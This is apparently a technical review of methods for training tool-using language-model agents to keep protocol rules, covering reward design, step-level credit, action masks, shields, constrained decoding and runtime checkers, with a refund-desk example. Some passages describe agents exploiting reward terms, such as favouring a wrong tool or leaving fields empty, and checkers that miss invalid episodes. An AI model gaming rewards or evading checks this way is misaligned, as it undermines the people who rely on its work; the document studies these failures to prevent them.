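A pass-or-fail reward gives a rollout 1 if it keeps every rule and 0 otherwise. This exactly matches the definition of validity, but it penalizes leaving a ticket open as much as sending a refund to a stranger.

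The reward can be the weighted share of rules a rollout keeps, which is the compliance score from AgentLTL. The weights determine which breaches the agent learns to prefer. With five equally weighted rules, a rollout that gets the amount wrong and leaves the ticket open scores 0.6, while one that issues a refund without an identity check scores 0.8, so training on that pair would favour the unchecked refund. If the identity rule has four times the weight of each other rule, the scores become 0.75 and 0.5, and training would favour the first rollout.

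Multiplying the sub-scores makes the whole reward zero if any of them is zero. If every sub-score is pass or fail, the product is too, so this design differs from a pass-or-fail reward only when some sub-scores can take intermediate values.

*Large penalty.* For one kind of breach, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the rollout's reward, large enough that the rest of the reward can't offset it.

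Research on tool use has tried several forms of this reward. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-N1 gives a pass-or-fail reward, *ToolRL* (2025) adds up separate scores for the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values, and Tool-Zero changes how strict these scores are as training proceeds.

### Why a sum can reward the wrong tool

Suppose a shop owes a customer a refund to her card. It has one tool for card refunds and another for store credit, and both take the same five arguments. The agent makes four attempts. One reward averages a score for the choice of tool (0 or 1) with the share of correct arguments, and the other multiplies the two.

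| Attempt | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, two of five arguments correct | 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 1.73 |
| Wrong tool, all arguments correct | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong tool, two of five arguments correct | 0.2 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong tool, no arguments correct | 0 | −1.30 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the average, the second attempt has a positive advantage, so training makes a carefully completed call to the wrong tool more likely. With the product, all three calls to the wrong tool become less likely. An unweighted sum has the same effect as the average, because GRPO removes the difference in scale.

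A weak agent learns less from the product. If all four attempts chose the wrong tool, every product would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group, whereas the sum would still reward more accurate arguments. *ToolSample* (2025) compromises by using a sum in which a correct argument name counts only if the tool's name is correct, and a correct value counts only if its argument name matches. A call to the wrong tool therefore earns little, even if its arguments are accurate.

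### Product against sum in ToolRLA

Liu tested the two forms on an assistant for investment advisers. The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, can call 15 basic tools and 5 that combine several calls. After a trial run in a sandbox, a test copy of the company's systems, exposed invented tool names and malformed arguments, Liu trained the agent with supervised fine-tuning on 4,200 traces. Liu then used GRPO on more than 10,000 queries, with eight rollouts for each, and finally DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, on 2,038 pairs that compliance officers had judged.

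The GRPO reward has four terms:

reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

correctness = name × coverage × accuracy

- Format is 1 if the output parses, has the right fields, includes a reasoning step and spells the tool names correctly. Otherwise it is 0.
- Name is 0 if the agent invents a tool and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of required tools that the agent called. Accuracy, between 0 and 1, measures the arguments in the sandbox.
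- Efficiency starts from 1 and falls in proportion to the steps beyond the shortest annotated solution, with a floor of 0.
- Compliance is −10 if a checker finds a regulatory violation, such as a guaranteed return, and 0 otherwise.

Only the correctness term is a product, so the veto is partial. A rollout with a format fault can still earn 2 points from correctness and efficiency, so the formula alone does not ensure Liu's claim that such a rollout cannot receive positive reinforcement. The efficiency formula can also cancel the penalty for a missing call. If a task needs four calls and the agent makes only three, all perfectly, coverage falls to 0.75 while the efficiency expression rises to 1.25. The stated range for efficiency ends at 1, so the actual program presumably caps it.

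The results come from an internal benchmark of 500 real queries:

| Training | Tool invocation errors | Tasks completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 40% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 68% | 10.5% |
| Then GRPO, pass or fail | 21% | 82% | 6.5% |
| Then GRPO, correctness as a sum | 22% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Then GRPO, correctness as a product | 15% | 88% | not given |
| Product, then DPO | 14% | 91% | 0.8% |

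The simplest reward, a pass-or-fail verdict, lowered the error rate from 38% to 21%, which was most of the eventual fall to 14%. Splitting the reward into parts and adding them up did no better, at 22%, but multiplying the parts instead lowered the rate to 15%. Liu's explanation is that with the sum, the model made up for wrong tools with good argument scores. If the rate counts one outcome per query, the difference between the sum and the product has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the choice of test queries is unlikely to explain it. But Liu reports no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the seven-point difference could be luck in a single run. The final drop from 15% to 14% is well within the noise.

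The product might have worked less well without the supervised stage. At the start of GRPO, 45% of rollouts already had a correctness score above zero, and this share rose to 78%. An agent that usually chose the wrong tools would have produced many groups in which every rollout scored zero. *ToolRL*, which uses an additive reward, reports better results when GRPO starts from the original model than when it follows supervised fine-tuning, so the best starting point may depend on how much partial credit the reward gives. A fault in the checker can also make the whole product zero. After a field name changed in one of the company's systems, accuracy scores were zero for two days.

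Of the 200 failures that Liu classified by hand, 39% were wrong argument values, 26% missing calls, 21% incomplete answers, 9% invented tool names and 5% borderline compliance cases. Most of the remaining errors were therefore of kinds that the reward needs a reference solution or a test system to detect. Fewer were invented tool names, which a program can check against a list.

### What a penalty of ten points does

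The other three terms of this reward add up to 3 at most, so any penalty above 3 ranks every violating rollout below every compliant one. GRPO's normalisation cancels out most of any further increase. For example, a group of eight might have three compliant rollouts that score 3, four that score 2, and one that would score 3 without its violation. The violating rollout's advantage is −2.52 with a penalty of 5, −2.62 with 10 and −2.64 with 20. This is consistent with Liu's finding that 20 gave no gain over 10, but it doesn't explain his finding that 5 was not enough.

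A large penalty weakens what the model learns from the other score differences in the group. If the eighth rollout had complied, the rollouts with 3 points would have had an advantage 2.0 higher than those with 2 points. With the ten-point penalty, the gap is only 0.32. If all eight rollouts commit a violation, the penalty lowers every score equally and doesn't affect the advantages, so the model learns only which violating rollout was otherwise best.

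It is uncertain how much the penalty improved compliance. Removing it left the tool error rate at 15%, and Liu writes that violations rose but doesn't say by how much. In the main comparison, training with the sum that included the penalty gave a violation rate of 6.2%, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. The large improvement appears only in the final system, after DPO had trained the model to avoid replies that the checker accepted but the compliance officers did not. The table has no violation rate for the product before DPO, so readers can't tell from it how much each stage contributed.

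### The deployment figures

The summary of *ToolRLA* presents the fall from 38% to 14% as an outcome of three months in production, but both numbers match the internal benchmark, and the table of production data contains no tool error rate. That table compares the new agent with the system that it replaced:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who had to retry manually | 28% | 9% |
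| Advisers who gave up | 35% | 14% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Time per consultation | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |

There was no control group. The old system passed each query through three separate modules. The new one is a single model with different tools and training, and failed queries are regularly added to its training data. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Liu also reports the same rise in completed tasks, from 88% to 91%, as both the effect of DPO on the benchmark and the effect of the added data in production. The deployment suggests that the complete system was useful to more than 80 advisers, but it gives no evidence that the product works better than the sum as a reward.

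### Training on AgentLTL's compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez provide a closer test of protocol checks as a reward, because their compliance score measures the order and number of calls as well as their content. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about four billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The training set had 300 examples from 15 workflow patterns, each with three to eight calls to four arithmetic tools. The model made one pass through the data with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 4,800 rollouts in total. Training took about 317 hours on one small machine.

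The reward combined three terms:

reward = 0.5 × compliance score + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness

The answer term is 1 for a correct number, 0.1 for a wrong number in the right format and 0 for any other output. Closeness compares the rollout with a reference trace. An extra call, a missing call or a different tool adds 1 to the distance d between them, and the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. Closeness is e⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for an identical trace and 0.37 after one extra call. At the refund desk, closeness would fall as much for a harmless second lookup of the order as for a missing identity check, so only the compliance score could distinguish the two.

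Elkoussy and Perez tested the model before and after training on four held-out sets of short tasks and on the full benchmark of longer ones:

| Test set | Tasks | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patterns, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Training patterns, extra calls added | 100 | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
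| Training patterns, new tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |
| – simpler version in training | | 0.616 → 0.878 | 30.0% → 73.3% |
| – some shared elements in training | | 0.525 → 0.724 | 4.2% → 49.5% |
| – no counterpart in training | | 0.606 → 0.724 | 13.3% → 46.7% |

Both measures improved on every set. The gain on unseen patterns is the most informative of the short-task results. One of these patterns repeats a call until a running total reaches a target, and the other chooses the next tool based on the last result. Neither pattern appeared in training, although the same tools and many other branching tasks did. Correct answers rose from 3 to 18 out of 39, an increase too large to attribute to the small sample. In the set with new tool names, a call such as "verify_checksum" replaces "tool_a" but performs the same arithmetic,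 so the improvement there shows that the model had not merely memorised sequences of names.

The group with no counterpart in training contains only one workflow, in which the agent explores a network of nodes with two tools absent from the training set. If the twelve benchmark workflows have equal numbers of tasks, the increase from 13.3% to 46.7% is from 4 to 14 correct answers out of 30. This supports some transfer to new tools, but only for one kind of procedure.

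On the full benchmark, the trained model's compliance score was 0.775, close to the 0.789 of Gemma-4-31B, a much larger model without special training. Part of the improvement came from stopping the model from repeating calls in loops, since the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On the short tasks, the number of calls hardly changed, so the gains there must come from choosing and ordering the calls better.

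Fully valid traces score 1 and no trace scores below 0, so the share of valid traces cannot exceed the average score. At least 22.5% of the traces the trained model produced unaided on the full benchmark therefore broke a rule, and the true share could be far higher.

Training also lowered the compliance score on 3 of the 17 patterns in the short test sets. On a small nested loop, in which the agent repeats one series of calls inside another, correct answers dropped from 85.7% to 14.3% and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560, though only seven tasks used this pattern. Elkoussy and Perez argue that the original model had passed almost by accident, with very short traces that never carried out the loop. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.956 on rules that include the sequence and number of calls. In the full benchmark, the workflow that combines nested loops with branches stayed at 0% correct.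 Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the compliance reward gives no guidance when the model cannot produce even a partial trace, and propose rewarding the completion of smaller parts of the procedure.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from checking the protocol. Half of the reward depended on correct answers and closeness to the reference trace, and rewarding closeness also favours the right calls in the right order. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a run that leaves out any part of the reward. A reward for correct answers alone might have produced some of the gain in compliance, because in these tasks the answer depends on the calls. The evidence also comes from one small model and simulated arithmetic tools that never fail. Elkoussy and Perez say they don't know whether the reward would work as well on larger models, which can more easily skip steps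 and still answer correctly.

### Assigning credit to single steps

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. If the refund agent greets the customer, looks up the right order, issues a refund without an identity check and closes the ticket, a low score makes all of these actions less likely, including the correct ones. Useful actions also appear in successful rollouts, which partly offsets these undeserved penalties over many groups, but this takes more data as traces get longer.

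A checker for ordering rules can often locate the relevant step. *GLARE* compiles temporal-logic formulas into automata and gives a reward when an action changes the automaton's state. For the identity rule, the state would change when an identity check succeeds or a refund is issued without one, so the reward or penalty would apply to that call. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, *GLARE* reports a 12.1% higher success rate than ordinary GRPO and an 8.1% improvement over language-model judges while using 15% as much compute as the judges.

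*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a checker that evaluates the whole task at the end. Developers first split it into its separate checks and confirm that these still reproduce the original verdict. The system then searches for a small set of checks whose results, if different, would have changed the score. It uses the log to find the actions that satisfied, revealed or violated those checks, and adds a limited correction to those actions' advantage. Where the log shows no clear link between actions and checks, the system uses the ordinary GRPO advantage.

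Li and colleagues compared this approach with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In WebShop, the other test environment, an agent must find and buy a product that meets stated requirements.

| Reward | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Separate reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Credit linked to random actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
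| Credit linked to the responsible actions | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Rewarding each check separately produced about two thirds of the total gain, so partial credit helped much more here than in Liu's comparison between a sum and a pass-or-fail reward. The two studies used different tasks, models and checks, and the benefit of partial credit probably depends on whether passing some checks can make up for failing others in harmful ways. Random links provided the same amount of detail in the wrong places and added almost nothing, which shows that the remaining gain depends on finding the right actions.

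These experiments measure task success. The one closest to the refund desk uses τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of the shop's records and on its policies. Qwen3-8B completed 56.6% of retail tasks when trained with the method, compared with 39.1% when trained with ordinary GRPO.

Blame for a missing call is harder to assign, because the log contains no action to attach it to. If the agent never closes a ticket, the developer can define the closing message as the action that finalises the case and attach the blame to that. Without such a definition, the method makes no correction. This matters for protocols because missing calls caused most of the failed checks in the *MANTRA* tests. Writing the connection between a checker and the log took 6.5 to 11.5 hours per environment, and someone has to update it whenever the rules change.

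## Blocking invalid actions while the agent trains

An agent receives a reward or penalty only after it has tried an action. Making invalid actions impossible lowers the training invalid rate more directly. Action masking removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. A shield can do the same, or it can let the agent choose and then replace a forbidden action. Grammar-constrained generation applies a mask to text as the model writes it. All three can bring the training invalid rate to zero for the rules they enforce, but they may leave the agent's unaided invalid rate high.

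### How a mask changes what the agent learns

The agent's network gives every available action a score, z. Without a mask, the probability of an action is e^z for that action divided by the sum of e^z over all actions. A mask restricts the sum to valid actions:

masked π(a) = e^z(a) ÷ (sum of e^z(b) over all valid actions b) if a is valid, and 0 if a is invalid

In practice, the program replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number before it computes the probabilities.

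After the agent takes action a, training changes each score in proportion to:

- advantage × (1 − masked π(a)) for the action taken
- −advantage × masked π(b) for every other valid action b
- 0 for every invalid action

An invalid action's score receives no gradient because the masked formula leaves it out, so changing it can't affect how likely the chosen action is. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally scored actions and a reward of 1 for choosing the first. Without a mask, the gradients for the four scores are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is invalid and masked, they are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The paper also proves that this is the correct gradient for the agent and mask combined. Training therefore optimises the combination and doesn't train the agent to behave well without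 the mask.

Consider the refund agent before it has checked a customer's identity. It can check identity, ask for a photo of the product, or issue a refund, which is invalid at this point. All three actions start with a score of 0. Training under the mask then raises the score for checking identity to +2 and lowers the score for the photo to −2:

| Action | Before training, no mask | After training, with mask | After training, mask removed |
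|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | 33.3% | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Ask for a photo | 33.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Issue refund (invalid) | 33.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The refund's probability without the mask drops from 33% to about 12% because a valid action's score rose. The refund's own score is still 0, and nothing has taught the agent to avoid it. This drop isn't guaranteed. If the agent had started with a strong preference for the photo, with a score of +2 for the photo and −2 for the other valid action, the refund's probability would have started at 12% and climbed to 33% as the two scores crossed, before falling again. In a real network, the scores also share weights, so training on valid actions can raise or lower an invalid action's score.

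Without a mask, a penalty directly lowers the refund's own score. If the agent starts out equally likely to check identity, ask for a photo or issue the refund, and the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the first update changes the three scores on average in proportion to +1/3, 0 and −1/3. The agent learns to avoid the refund, but at the start one in three of its decisions is to issue a refund without checking identity.

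### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which the agent earns points for harvesting resources and bringing them home. At each step, the agent picks a square and orders the unit there to act. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a randomly picked square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

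Some agents trained with a mask on the choice of unit and target. Others had no mask and lost 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The researchers also tested mask-trained agents without the mask. The table gives averages over four training runs, with the best penalty setting for each map:

| Map | Points with penalty | Points with mask | Points after mask removal | Invalid unit picks per episode after mask removal |
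|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the 16×16 map the agent picked an invalid unit at more than four fifths of steps. Random picks would fail 99% of the time, so the agent had improved without being taught to avoid these errors, much as in the refund example. It still earned far more points than any agent trained with a penalty on that map, but an agent that is wrong at most steps depends on its mask. The counts also understate the problem because they omit picks of units belonging to someone else and errors in the details of an order, which the mask never covered.

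On the smallest map, the agent with a 0.01-point penalty scored 40 and made almost no invalid picks, even without a mask. On larger maps, most penalised agents also stopped making invalid picks, but they rarely found a reward. Penalties therefore work when the agent can find valid and useful actions by chance, and masks help most when it can't. A language model that has already learned the tool format from examples can probably find such actions, like the agent on the smallest map. Liu's investment assistant, for instance, already made many valid calls when its reinforcement learning began.

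### Shields that replace an action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a program called a shield from rules in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the rules as a game against the environment to compute which actions could lead to an unavoidable violation. The shield then either gives the agent a list of safe actions, which amounts to a mask, or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

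A shield can therefore block an action that breaks no rule yet. In one experiment, the agent controls a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in two litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because the agent might then be unable to prevent an overflow. A shield could stop the refund agent from opening a ticket on its last permitted call, since the agent would have no call left to close it.

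When the shield replaces an action, the developer has to decide what the agent should learn from the one it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

- The proposed action receives a penalty. The agent learns that the action was unsafe, although the action never ran.
- The proposed action receives the reward that the replacement earned. The agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones.

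The penalty option avoids the main drawback of ordinary penalties because the agent must propose the error but never carries it out. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after training in both cases.

The shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. However, penalizing agents for corrected actions had a drawback. In the larger grid world, the only agent that found the best route received no such penalties and gave the shield three ranked actions at each step.

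More recent tools make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the environment model automatically for a family of grid worlds and trains agents with a masked version of a standard algorithm. It presents the shield as letting the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error which actions to avoid. This saves effort during training, but an agent that later runs without the shield will not have learned to avoid those actions.

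### Constrained generation of tool calls

A language model writes a tool call one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In grammar-constrained generation, a program determines at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid call and masks the rest. This can guarantee that the call parses, names an existing tool and contains the required arguments. The program can also enforce the identity rule by excluding the refund tool until an identity check has succeeded. It could enforce the ticket rule by preventing the agent from ending the conversation while a ticket is open, but the promise rule still needs a judge.

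*MENTOR* (2026), a shield for tool-using language models, masks forbidden calls and raises the probability of calls that advance the required procedure. Because it constrains each argument separately, it can still let through a call whose arguments are acceptable individually but unsafe together. At the refund desk, for example, the order number and the amount might both appear in the shop's records but belong to different orders. *MENTOR* therefore also checks the finished call and returns advice to the agent.

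Token masks can also change which valid call the model makes. Suppose the model would start a call with "refund_" 90% of the time and "escalate" 10% of the time. After "refund_", it would write "paypal" 99% of the time and "card" 1% of the time, but the shop has no PayPal tool. A filter that retries whole calls until one is valid would produce a card refund about 8% of the time and an escalation 92% of the time. The token mask allows "refund_" because a valid tool name starts that way, then leaves "card" as the only option, so it produces a card refund 90% of the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes this distortion and argues that constrained output should preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid sequences, as the retrying filter does.

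During training, this distortion fills the rollouts with calls to which the model assigns low probability. A reward for correct results can teach the model to write "escalate" from the start, if some rollouts contain it. If the reward covers only validity, every rollout scores the same and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

### Sampling with the mask and scoring without it

Reinforcement learning uses the model's probabilities both to generate a rollout and to compute the update. GRPO usually compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. If the program applies the mask only during sampling, this comparison is wrong even before the model changes. In the refund example, "card" has a probability of 100% with the mask and 1% without it, so the ratio is 0.01 instead of 1. With the 20% clipping used in ToolRLA, a good rollout would then contribute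 only a hundredth of its normal update at that token. A bad rollout would contribute nothing there, because the formula would treat the token as already much less likely than when it was sampled.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar problem with masks that exclude improbable tokens, whether or not they are valid. The fix is to save each mask during sampling and apply it again when computing the update. This should also work for a mask of invalid tokens. It restores the correct ratio but also the zero gradient, so the model learns nothing directly about the blocked tokens.

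Huang and Ontañón tested the mismatch in their game by applying the mask when sampling actions but not when updating the policy. Their agents still learned the task, but each update changed their behaviour much more than when the mask applied to both steps. On the 24×24 map, the agents needed 49% of the training period to solve the task, instead of 18%.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses unmasked probabilities for both rewards and updates. The study trained three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on outputs that a grammar forced to be valid. The models translated English into written sign-language glosses, classified abstracts and extracted names. For each input, a frozen copy of the model scored four candidates on how likely the output was given the input, and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Tuccio and colleagues argue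 that masked probabilities hide an important warning sign, since a sequence can look likely under the mask even if the model had to take very unlikely steps to produce it. Their method doesn't use GRPO's ratio, so it avoids the ratio error described above.

Scoring without the mask lets training change the scores of invalid tokens, but it doesn't reliably lower them. Invalid tokens lose probability when a good rollout makes a valid token more likely, and gain probability when a bad rollout makes a valid token less likely. Advantages in each *GrammarRL* group sum to zero, as they do in GRPO, so these effects cancel out at any step that all the rollouts in a group share.

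The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original models under the same grammar. But Tuccio and colleagues tested them only with the grammar switched on, which guaranteed valid outputs both before and after training. None of the language-model studies discussed here reports how often models trained with invalid tokens blocked produce invalid outputs once the blocking is removed. The closest measurement comes from Huang and Ontañón's game study, which used small networks with no prior knowledge of the task.

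The experiment also shows that a model can learn to produce valid but useless outputs. In the name-extraction task, an empty field always satisfies the grammar. When the reward depended only on how likely the output was, the smallest model left empty 23.7% of the fields that should have contained a name, compared with 8.6% before training. A refund agent could likewise learn never to issue a refund, which would satisfy its mask, unless the reward also depends on helping the customer.

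### Listing valid actions in the prompt

A developer can avoid the sampling mismatch by telling the model what is allowed instead of changing its probabilities. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the allowed chess moves in the prompt. If the model names any other move, the rollout ends with a fixed penalty and the move is never played. The model can still make the error, so the training invalid rate isn't automatically zero. Ordinary GRPO applies because the model generates every output from its own probabilities. An agent trained this way may come to rely on the list, so a developer who plans to remove it should test the agent without it.

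Papers on agent training also use "masking" to mean leaving text out of the training update, which doesn't block any actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends leaving out tool results because the model didn't write them. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves out entire rollouts that run too long or never reach an answer. The agent still produces these rollouts and gets no signal to avoid them.

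*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) suggests that this signal can matter a lot. The researchers trained a model on a teacher's feedback but removed all feedback that would have made any of the model's outputs less likely. The model learned its training task, but on a different benchmark, τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed calls named tools that didn't exist. The experiment didn't test action masking, which removes negative feedback only for blocked actions.

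### When training touches real systems

Blocking is necessary when a single invalid action could do harm during training. Elkoussy and Perez's training run had 4,800 rollouts. If a refund agent trained on live accounts for that many conversations and issued an unchecked refund in 5% of them, it would issue 240 unchecked refunds. Training on a test copy of the shop's systems removes this danger, so the agent can make mistakes and learn from penalties. However, some systems are hard to copy faithfully, such as a bank's payment service or a mailbox with real correspondents.

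Even on live systems, the developer can let the model write a call but block its execution. For example, the program can intercept a premature refund, return an error message and penalize the agent for proposing it. The agent then learns to avoid the error without paying out any money. Developers should log proposed and executed calls separately to see how often the agent still proposes invalid ones. Blocked calls waste some rollouts, so a token mask may still be better for format errors early in training, when they are frequent and teach the agent little about the task.

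A developer who wants the agent to work without the mask can also remove it for part of the training. *CAMEL* (2025), a method for continuous control tasks, applies its mask at random so that the agent learns both with and without it. For a refund agent, the unmasked rollouts would have to run on a test copy or with execution blocked.

The program can also track how much the agent depends on the mask by logging the total probability of the invalid options at each step. This takes little extra computation because the program already has these probabilities before it applies the mask. In the three-action example, the logged total would be 33% at the start of training and 12% at the end, although every action taken was valid. The log covers only situations that the agent reaches with the mask on, so the developer still needs to test with the mask off to see how the agent behaves after an invalid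 call has failed and an error message has appeared in the trace.

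## Filtering, retrying and blocking after training

A developer can also run the checker while the trained agent serves customers. This can lower the rate of invalid outputs delivered to customers, but not the rate the agent would produce without the checker. The developer can run the check at several points, and the timing matters because an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone sees the final output.

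### Four ways to use the check

- Withholding: the agent finishes its output, the checker finds a breach, and the system delivers nothing or passes the case to a person.
- Retrying: the system discards a failed output and asks the model for another, until one passes or the retries run out.
- Choosing: the system generates several outputs, drops those that fail, and delivers the one that ranks highest on some other measure, such as the model's own probability.
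- Blocking: the checker examines each tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. If the call fails, the agent has to continue in some other way.

Withholding and retrying are post-hoc filtering in the strict sense, because they only require checking whether a finished output is valid. Choosing among outputs also requires a way to rank the valid ones. Blocking acts on an unfinished trace and changes what the agent does next, because the agent receives an error message instead of a tool result.

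Retrying a written answer takes only time and computation, but a refund agent may already have moved money by the time its trace is finished. If the agent issued a refund before the identity check, withholding its closing message doesn't recover the money, and restarting the conversation might lead it to pay the customer twice. Filtering therefore suits text replies and work on a disposable copy of the records, while actions that take effect immediately have to be blocked before they run.

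### Why retries help less than the average suggests

How much retrying helps depends on how failures are spread across requests. Suppose an agent breaks the protocol in 10% of its outputs. If every attempt at every request has an independent 10% chance of failing, eight attempts in a row will all fail for about one request in a hundred million. If the agent instead always fails on one request in ten and never on the others, retrying doesn't help, and 10% of requests never get a valid output.

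Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, analyses the cases in between. Let q(x) be the probability that an attempt at input x is invalid. If the attempts at one input are independent of each other, all k of them fail with probability q(x)ᵏ. Averaged over inputs, this gives:

average of q(x)ᵏ ≥ (average of q(x))ᵏ

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if every input has the same failure rate. Otherwise the hard inputs raise the left side by more than the easy inputs lower it.

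Putting a number on the gap requires an assumption about how failure rates vary. Zhang uses the beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α ÷ (α + β). The expected share of inputs on which all k attempts fail is then B(α + k, β) ÷ B(α, β), where B is the beta function. This ratio equals a simple product:

α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

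Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails given that all earlier ones failed. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, most inputs rarely fail and a few fail nearly every time, so the first attempt fails 10% of the time on average. After one failure, the second attempt fails 55% of the time, and after seven failures, the eighth fails 89% of the time, because each failure makes it more likely that the input is hard.

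| Attempts | Unsolved if all inputs fail equally often | Unsolved with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.6% |
| 16 | practically 0% | 0.9% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 only about halves the unsolved share. For large k, the share shrinks as k^(−β), rather than exponentially as it does when failure rates are equal.

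These parameters describe strong concentration, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results of two attempts at the same input. Zhang measured correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 in practice. With a mean failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.28, eight attempts would leave about 0.25% of inputs unsolved, still about 250,000 times the share if all inputs had the same failure rate.

The measurements come from a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that Zhang trained to turn English sentences into graphs of their meaning. The checker tests, among other things, that every reference in a graph leads somewhere and that the graph is connected and has no cycles. Zhang sampled eight outputs for each of 1,132 test sentences:

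| Training examples | One attempt invalid | All eight invalid | Compared with equal failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% | 13 times as many |
| 1,256 | 33% | 2.5% | 168 times as many |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.4% | over 100,000 times as many |

Long sentences were more likely to have no valid output. With 600 training examples, 18.9% of the longest quarter of sentences had none, compared with 6.2% of the shortest quarter. The best-trained model produced no valid output for five sentences, and the model with the least training had also failed on all five.

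A developer therefore can't use the average invalid rate to work out how many retries to allow. A better method is to sample several outputs for each test request and count the requests that never get a valid one. At the refund desk, these might be conversations in which a customer keeps demanding a refund to a different account, since the model sees the same demand on every retry. Telling the model which rule it broke changes the input, so it may help more than retrying without that information.

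Retries also need some randomness, which can cause errors. With the full training data, always taking the most likely next token gave an invalid graph for 4.4% of sentences, while random samples were invalid 12% of the time. It would make sense to take the most likely tokens on the first try and sample only if the result is invalid.

Zhang also tested choosing among the eight samples by delivering the valid output with the highest model probability, and compared this with a constrained generation method that guarantees a valid graph for every sentence. Outputs were scored out of 100 for agreement with the correct graph, with invalid outputs scoring zero. With 600 training examples, choosing scored 69.6 and the guaranteed method 76.5. With all 9,057 examples, when few inputs were persistently hard, the scores were 91.8 and 92.0, a difference within the margin of error.

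### A check at the end of the conversation

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested withholding on customer-service agents. A harness is the software around a model that supplies plans, runs tools and checks the work. The main experiment used six models and sixteen retail tasks from τ²-bench. In one version of the harness, the agent's own model checked each episode after it ended. The checker read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and rejected the episode if it judged the task incomplete. It couldn't see the shop's records, and the agent could not repair its work after a rejection.

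This study instead defines an episode as invalid if it fails the benchmark's test of the outcome, whatever the order of the agent's calls. Even if the order counted, a checker that is given only the last eight messages would probably miss a late identity check in a long conversation.

| Tasks | Invalid episodes rejected | Correct episodes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
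| Airline, small pilot | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In retail, the check lowered false passes from 131 to 48 of 229 episodes (57.2% to 21.0%). Another six invalid episodes passed the check, but they don't count as false passes because they ended without a claim of completion.

The 21.0% is a share of all 229 episodes, including those the checker withheld, so it understates the invalid rate among accepted episodes. If all the correct episodes ended normally, the check reduced that rate from 58.7% (131 of 223) to 38.7% (48 of 124).

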